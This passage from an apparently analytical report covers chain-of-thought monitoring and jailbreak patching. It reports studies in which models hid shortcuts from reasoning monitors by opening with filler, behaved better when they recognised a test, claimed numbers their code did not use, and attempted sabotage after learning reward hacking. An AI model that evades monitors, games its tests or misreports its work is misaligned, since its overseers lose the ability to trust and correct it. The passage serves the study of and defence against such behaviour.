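Concealment isn't inevitable, and several released models have had some training on their reasoning without obvious harm. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI says it accidentally let graders see the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during part of their training. It found no clear loss in monitors' ability to use the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

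The graders' scoring criteria probably explain much of the difference from Google's run. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model that mentioned one was more likely to lose points. OpenAI's graders scored other things, and seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised. The rest is about rare statements. OpenAI used the affected grader for 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, only 15 in every million training attempts would be involved. Over a very large training run, that might still be enough to teach the model not to mention such goals, and OpenAI's general measure of how informative the reasoning is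 would barely change. The reviewer thought this kind of suppression was unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

The kind of mistakes a monitor makes also matters. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simple penalties from real monitors failed to stop shortcuts, while less accurate simulated monitors with uncorrelated errors did better. This is probably because every kind of shortcut still risks a penalty when a monitor misses, say, 30% of them at random. If a monitor always misses one style of shortcut, a model can avoid the penalty every time by adopting that style.

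Developers may also be able to repair reasoning that has become less informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) rewarded models for reasoning more closely connected to their final output. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models with degraded reasoning. The developer still has to fix the problems that this training makes easier to see.

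The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the 13 or more models in one study could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning less than 10% of the time. This was reassuring because a model with so little control should find it hard to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. It is less reassuring now because GPT-6 Astra has much more control.

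### Tests kept out of training

A developer can detect concealment with a check that is not used in training and that measures what the model does instead of what it writes about its actions. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) show how much such a check can add. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on programming problems that each had one visible test and several hidden ones. The main shortcut was to write a program that simply returned the answer to the visible test.

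A model can settle on that shortcut before doing any real reasoning. Zhou and Tao therefore cut the reasoning off early, checked whether the model would already give its eventual answer, and penalised it if so. They trained six models this way, three from different random starting points for each of two versions of the monitor. By the end of training, the median suspicion score was zero in all six.

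In three of the six models, between 9.4% and 15.6% of programs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. In the other three, between 88.3% and 93.8% did, close to the 98.4% for a model trained without a monitor. Some models had learned to open their reasoning with generic planning and filler, which pushed the shortcut past the part that the monitor checked. A developer who relied on the suspicion score would have thought all six equally safe. The researchers chose training settings in which shortcuts are common, so the percentages are weak evidence about other models. The three better models might also have got worse with more training.

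Hidden tests work for checking programs because a program either passes or fails. For other tasks, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into the test, and software automatically detects when a model takes one. This works even if the model doesn't mention the shortcut, and no human or AI judge has to interpret its answer. However, the software recognises only the shortcuts that somebody built in.

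A hidden test also has to include kinds of tasks that the training didn't. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) studied an Anthropic model that had learned reward hacking and then attempted sabotage when used as a coding agent. After safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well on chat-style tests. Those tests are weak evidence about its behaviour as a coding agent, even if none of their questions appeared in the training.

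### How hidden tests wear out

A hidden test stops being independent if the developer keeps using its results to decide what to change, even if its questions never enter the training data. Suppose retraining never removes a failure, but each new version has a 5% chance of passing the test anyway. A pass on the first attempt would be fairly good evidence of a fix. But a developer who retrained and retested up to 20 times, stopping at the first version that passed, would have a 64% chance of passing without fixing the failure.

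Failures could also become hidden across generations of models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that developers who use monitors to find and repair faulty training tasks might put evolutionary pressure on models' reasoning over successive training runs.

Models can also get better at recognising tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment from November 2026 that used a task with a tempting shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

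Fable 5.2 also took almost none of the shortcuts in most of the author's other test environments. Some of the cases that the graders flagged looked like grading errors at first, but a closer reading showed that the model had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code. It also exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. The experiment took only a couple of days, but it suggests that a low score on planted shortcuts may be a poor guide to how a model handles unplanned ones. In related work, *Why do models task game* found that how likely DeepSeek v4 Pro was to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

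Developers can slow this wear by keeping some tests for a single use and regularly replacing the rest. For *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI piloted a check based on recent conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. Real conversations constantly supply new material and probably look less like a test, but they are much less useful for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no examples.

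## When should a patch ship at once, and when should it be tested first?

A developer that tests a patch before shipping it may catch anything the patch breaks, but leaves the exploit open in the meantime. System administrators, who install patches for ordinary software on an organisation's computers, have long faced the same choice. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) gave them a formula for making it in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*.

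### The cost of haste and the cost of waiting

Each day after a patch comes out, the administrator compares two expected costs, meaning the damage from an event multiplied by its probability. The administrator should install the patch on the first day *t* when:

*p*<sub>fail</sub>(*t*) × cost of a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ *p*<sub>breach</sub>(*t*) × cost of a break-in

Here *p*<sub>fail</sub> is the chance that the patch is faulty, and *p*<sub>breach</sub> is the chance of a break-in without the patch. Over time, *p*<sub>fail</sub> falls because other people install the patch and report its faults. Meanwhile, *p*<sub>breach</sub> rises as more attackers learn of the flaw and get tools to exploit it, and at some point the two sides cross.

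Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities to estimate how quickly faults in patches come to light. Of the 112 entries with a patch they could assess, 20 (about 18%) had one that the vendor later revised or withdrew. Half of those faults came to light within 17.5 days, but one took 500. Three of the replacement patches were faulty too. The risk from a new patch seemed to level off after about 10 days and again after about 30, so they suggested installing at one of those times.

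The paper had no good figures for the chance of a break-in, which depends on the organisation, so it based the 10 and 30 days only on the record of faulty patches. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. In Mandiant's data for 2025, the first attack came on average about a week before the patch, so an administrator whose software is a likely target can't safely wait 10 days.

The method also depends on other people installing the patch first. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. The developer of a hosted model usually can't learn from earlier adopters, because its patch reaches all users at once. It can reduce its risk only by testing the patch or releasing it to some users before the rest.

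In an invented example, a developer has trained a classifier to block a new jailbreak. If it ships the classifier untested, there is a 20% chance of a regression that does $1 million of damage. Every two days of testing halve that chance. Each day of delay also adds half a percentage point to the chance that somebody uses the jailbreak to do $5 million of damage. The cost of releasing the classifier is the same on any day, so the table leaves it out.

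| Days of testing | Expected cost of a regression | Expected cost of misuse | Total | Total if misuse is ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $141,000 | $25,000 | $166,000 | $391,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| 3 | $71,000 | $75,000 | $146,000 | $821,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 6 | $25,000 | $150,000 | $175,000 | $1,525,000 |

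The two costs are equal just before day 3, when their total is also lowest, so the developer should test for about three days. If attackers move ten times as fast, the developer should ship the patch at once, because a day of testing would save about $59,000 in expected regressions but add $250,000 in expected misuse.

In the faster case, the crossing rule gives the wrong answer. The two costs cross after about 15 hours, when they total about $320,000, whereas shipping at once would cost $200,000. Beattie and colleagues write that the crossing point minimises the total risk, but this is true only for some curves. It is safer to compare what another day of testing would save with what another day of exposure would cost.

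Faster tests also change the answer. If automated tests halved the risk every three hours, six hours of testing would be worthwhile even against the faster attackers, with a total expected cost of about $112,500. A quick way to undo the patch would favor shipping at once. If the developer could limit the damage from a bad classifier to $200,000 by withdrawing it, shipping at once would have an expected cost of $40,000, and a day of testing would raise that to about $53,000 even against the slower attackers.

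A real developer has to guess at most of these numbers. An administrator who waits too long to patch has to clean up after the break-in, but when an AI company leaves a jailbreak open, much of the damage may fall on people who never used the model. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore test for too long. Governments can push it to ship sooner, as happened with the Fable 5 shutdown.

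### How often security fixes go wrong

Software developers get security fixes wrong often enough to justify some testing. In 2017, researchers found that 14.2% of the vulnerabilities they studied in open-source software had needed more than one fix. This excludes cases where the developers had finished within a day, since these were probably single fixes released in parts. In the 50 remaining cases that the researchers examined by hand, the first fix was incomplete in 26 and introduced a new error in 17, with four cases in both groups. They estimated that about 7% of all security fixes are incomplete and about 5% cause new problems. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could find a later fix only if its description mentioned the vulnerability or the earlier fix.

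Developers typically took about a month to repair a fix that had caused a new error, and about six months to finish an incomplete one. Incomplete fixes probably took longer because they look fine until somebody attacks them, while users notice when a program stops working. A few days of ordinary testing would probably miss many incomplete fixes, so to find them a developer needs somebody to attack the patched system.

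Researchers found that Linux kernel developers often left a fix incomplete because the visible symptoms of a crash misled them or because they overlooked similar code elsewhere. Patches for jailbreaks can fail in much the same way when they block one wording but not others.

AI models can write software patches quickly but make similar mistakes. The security company 1Password tested more than 6,000 AI-written patches for six recent vulnerabilities, and the models often treated symptoms instead of causes, according to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26% of the patches fixed the flaw without weakening security elsewhere or making a wrong change. The models worked from instructions of mixed accuracy and the test covered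 few vulnerabilities, so the percentage could be quite different in other conditions. If a model writes a patch in minutes, checking it may well become the slowest part of the job.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known failure of a rapid security update happened in July 2024, when a faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*).

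CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated it. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new versions of the program, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. To respond faster to new threats, CrowdStrike also sent small configuration files that specified what behaviour Falcon should look for. It ran an automated check on these files but did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them.

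On 19 July one of the files contained bad data, and a bug in the automated check let it through. CrowdStrike had stress-tested that type of file in March and had since released four others without trouble, so it trusted the check. The file made Falcon read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not restart those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

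CrowdStrike's file was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done no harm. If the company had first sent it to 1% of the computers that crashed, and had noticed the problem before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike's file was configuration data, not code, and an AI company can make the same mistake if it lets classifiers or system prompts skip the tests it requires for new weights. An AI company can recover more easily, because it can restore the old version for everyone. But it may take longer to notice a fault, since a slightly worse answer is much harder to spot than a crashed computer.

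### Grading how urgent a jailbreak is

To decide whether to hurry, a developer needs to know how dangerous the exploit is. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is an attempt to measure this for hacking. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for answers that match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences. Answers score lower if an attacker needs expertise to tell the good ones from the bad.
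- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores 0.

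The developer adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 include a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks.

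Staff can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another one. The rule makes it harder for a company to downplay an inconvenient result, but it also prevents staff from correcting the level when the formula overstates a risk.

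Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a very common software component. It imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have given attackers a large capability gain. Today the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore 0.

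A severity level can therefore go out of date. It falls as other tools catch up, and it rises if somebody publishes a confidential technique. A developer that patches a jailbreak in a hurry has good reason to grade the jailbreak again a few months later, because the patch may by then be blocking harmless work for little benefit.

Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what other tools already offer could also weaken the incentive to fix it. Suppose three companies' models all give the same dangerous help when jailbroken. Each company could point to the other two and give its own jailbreak a low score. The scores would be accurate, since fixing one model would hardly slow an attacker down, but all three models would stay vulnerable.

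The four axes fit the timing model fairly well. Capability gain and breadth mostly affect how much damage an attack would do, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability mostly affect how soon one is likely. A high total is a reason to ship sooner. But none of the axes covers the harm a hasty patch might do, so two jailbreaks at the same level may still need different treatment if fixing one takes a new filter and fixing the other takes new weights.

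CNAS proposed a similar set of axes in June 2026, four days before Anthropic published its plans. CNAS designed them for all kinds of jailbreaks, including those that get a model to help with biological weapons.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Universality |
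| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How easily they can use it in an attack | Ease of weaponisation | Partly covered by diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

The depth of a jailbreak is also useful to consider, because one that works for a single answer may fail on a task that takes an agent hundreds of steps. Depth can change quickly. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

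The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to judge how severe each attack is. They would receive reports, reproduce the attack and try it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from a patch to identity checks or a shutdown. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would reduce the damage even if the jailbreak still worked.

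Companies currently grade flaws in their own products, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise models that have survived outside testing. Two companies can also grade the same jailbreak very differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

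The objection is strong, and the rule against lowering a level only partly answers it. A company that wanted a low level could still give low scores on the individual axes, especially capability gain, which requires the most judgement. But government graders would have their own interests, and the argument over Fable 5 suggests that a company might not trust their verdict. An independent body with published criteria would be more credible to both sides, provided it could see the evidence.

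In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A shared scale would make companies' grades easier to compare, but it would do less to reduce the conflict of interest if companies still did their own grading.

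### A quick filter first, retraining later

A developer can often avoid choosing between speed and testing by releasing a crude fix that is easy to undo while preparing a better one. OpenAI did this with the flattering version of GPT-4o when it edited the system prompt before restoring the previous model. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter that it later replaced.

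These cases show that the approach is practical, but they are weak evidence of how much harm it prevents. Nobody measured how much flattery the edited prompt removed, and Anthropic did not publish catch rates for its biology filters. The best evidence for quick filters is still the test of weekly classifier updates by Piet and colleagues. The updated classifier caught nearly all of the public jailbreaks of 2023, but the test did not include attackers who were adapting to it.

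The main danger is that the temporary filter becomes permanent. Once the exploit is blocked, the company has less reason to hurry to replace the filter, while users continue to run into false positives. The company could guard against this by setting a date by which it must replace the filter or justify keeping it.

### Regression suites

A regression suite is most useful when it runs quickly and automatically, because the developer can then test even an urgent patch. OpenAI used stored jailbreaks in this way to check GPT-6 Astra. After its outage, CrowdStrike extended its automated tests to every existing type of rapid update, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

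A test suite that keeps its old tests can catch a new patch that undoes an earlier one. With the learned prefixes that Arif and colleagues trained, later patches undid the first, and only the old tests would have revealed it. The PatchBench results are a reason to also include harmless requests that resemble the attack.

A test suite can't catch a failure that nobody wrote a test for, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. Testing also helps only if a failed test affects the decision to release, and OpenAI released its August 2026 update to ChatGPT despite the regression on self-harm.

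### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small group and watches for problems before releasing it more widely. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of Falcon, and has since added deployment stages and acceptance checks for rapid updates. A staged release works well for catching obvious, common faults, such as crashes.

A staged release is less likely to catch rare or subtle faults. If a patch causes a serious failure in one conversation in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and then somebody has to recognise it. OpenAI tried the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of users first, but took their approval as a good sign. To learn more from a staged release, a developer has to decide beforehand what would count as a problem and measure something other than whether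 users are happy.

How much a staged release of a safety patch helps also depends on the kind of exploit. A patch against prompt injection makes each user who gets it safer, even while others are still waiting. With a jailbreak, the attacker is a user, and can continue as long as one of their accounts has the old version. A staged release may therefore do little to stop a known jailbreak until it reaches nearly everyone. The developer could give the patch to suspicious accounts first.

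### Rollback and fixed versions

Rollback means returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, whereas Anthropic could delete the length limits from Claude Code's system prompt at once. A quick withdrawal isn't enough if the update can leave systems unable to recover, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. CrowdStrike promised to test rollback before future releases. This is sensible for AI companies too, because they would learn before an emergency whether the old version still works with the rest of the product.

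Rolling back a security patch reopens the exploit. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping the fix separate from other changes. If it releases a jailbreak fix together with a new personality and the personality turns out badly, it has to either keep the bad personality or reopen the jailbreak. If the fix is in its own classifier, the developer can restore the old model and keep the protection.

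Fixed version numbers help researchers as well as customers. In 2023, Chen and colleagues could compare two dated versions of GPT-4, and their comparison is evidence that unannounced changes occur and can be large. The version of GPT-5 that Kirgis and colleagues tested, however, could change while keeping the same name. Customers who keep old versions still aren't necessarily better off overall, since they may miss later safety fixes.

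A fixed version can also be less stable than customers expect. CrowdStrike's customers could stay on an older version of Falcon, but they still received the rapid files. Similarly, an AI company can change how a dated model behaves by replacing the classifier in front of it, without changing the model's weights. Replacing the classifier is probably the best compromise for urgent security fixes, because the customer's product keeps the same model and attackers can't avoid the fix by choosing an old version. The company should still announce the change, so that customers know where to look if something breaks.

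### Outside retesting

The person who found an exploit is often well placed to tell whether a patch has closed it. UK AISI's repeated tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, for example, gave better evidence of improvement than a company's own retest could. But outside testers need a working copy of the patched system and enough time to test it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could verify the final fix.

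Other organisations now test models without being invited to. Gray Swan runs its own tests on each new release and publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a minimum standard for safeguards that consists entirely of defences some developers already use.

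If an outside test contained only harmful requests, a company could score well by blocking too much. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) therefore introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. Developers could train on the public tests, so a good score on those is weaker evidence than a good score on private questions.

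These public comparisons can show whether one release is safer than the last, but a company may change its classifiers several times between releases. To measure the effect of a single patch, testers would need to run the same questions immediately before and after it, so the company would have to tell them when the patch is coming.
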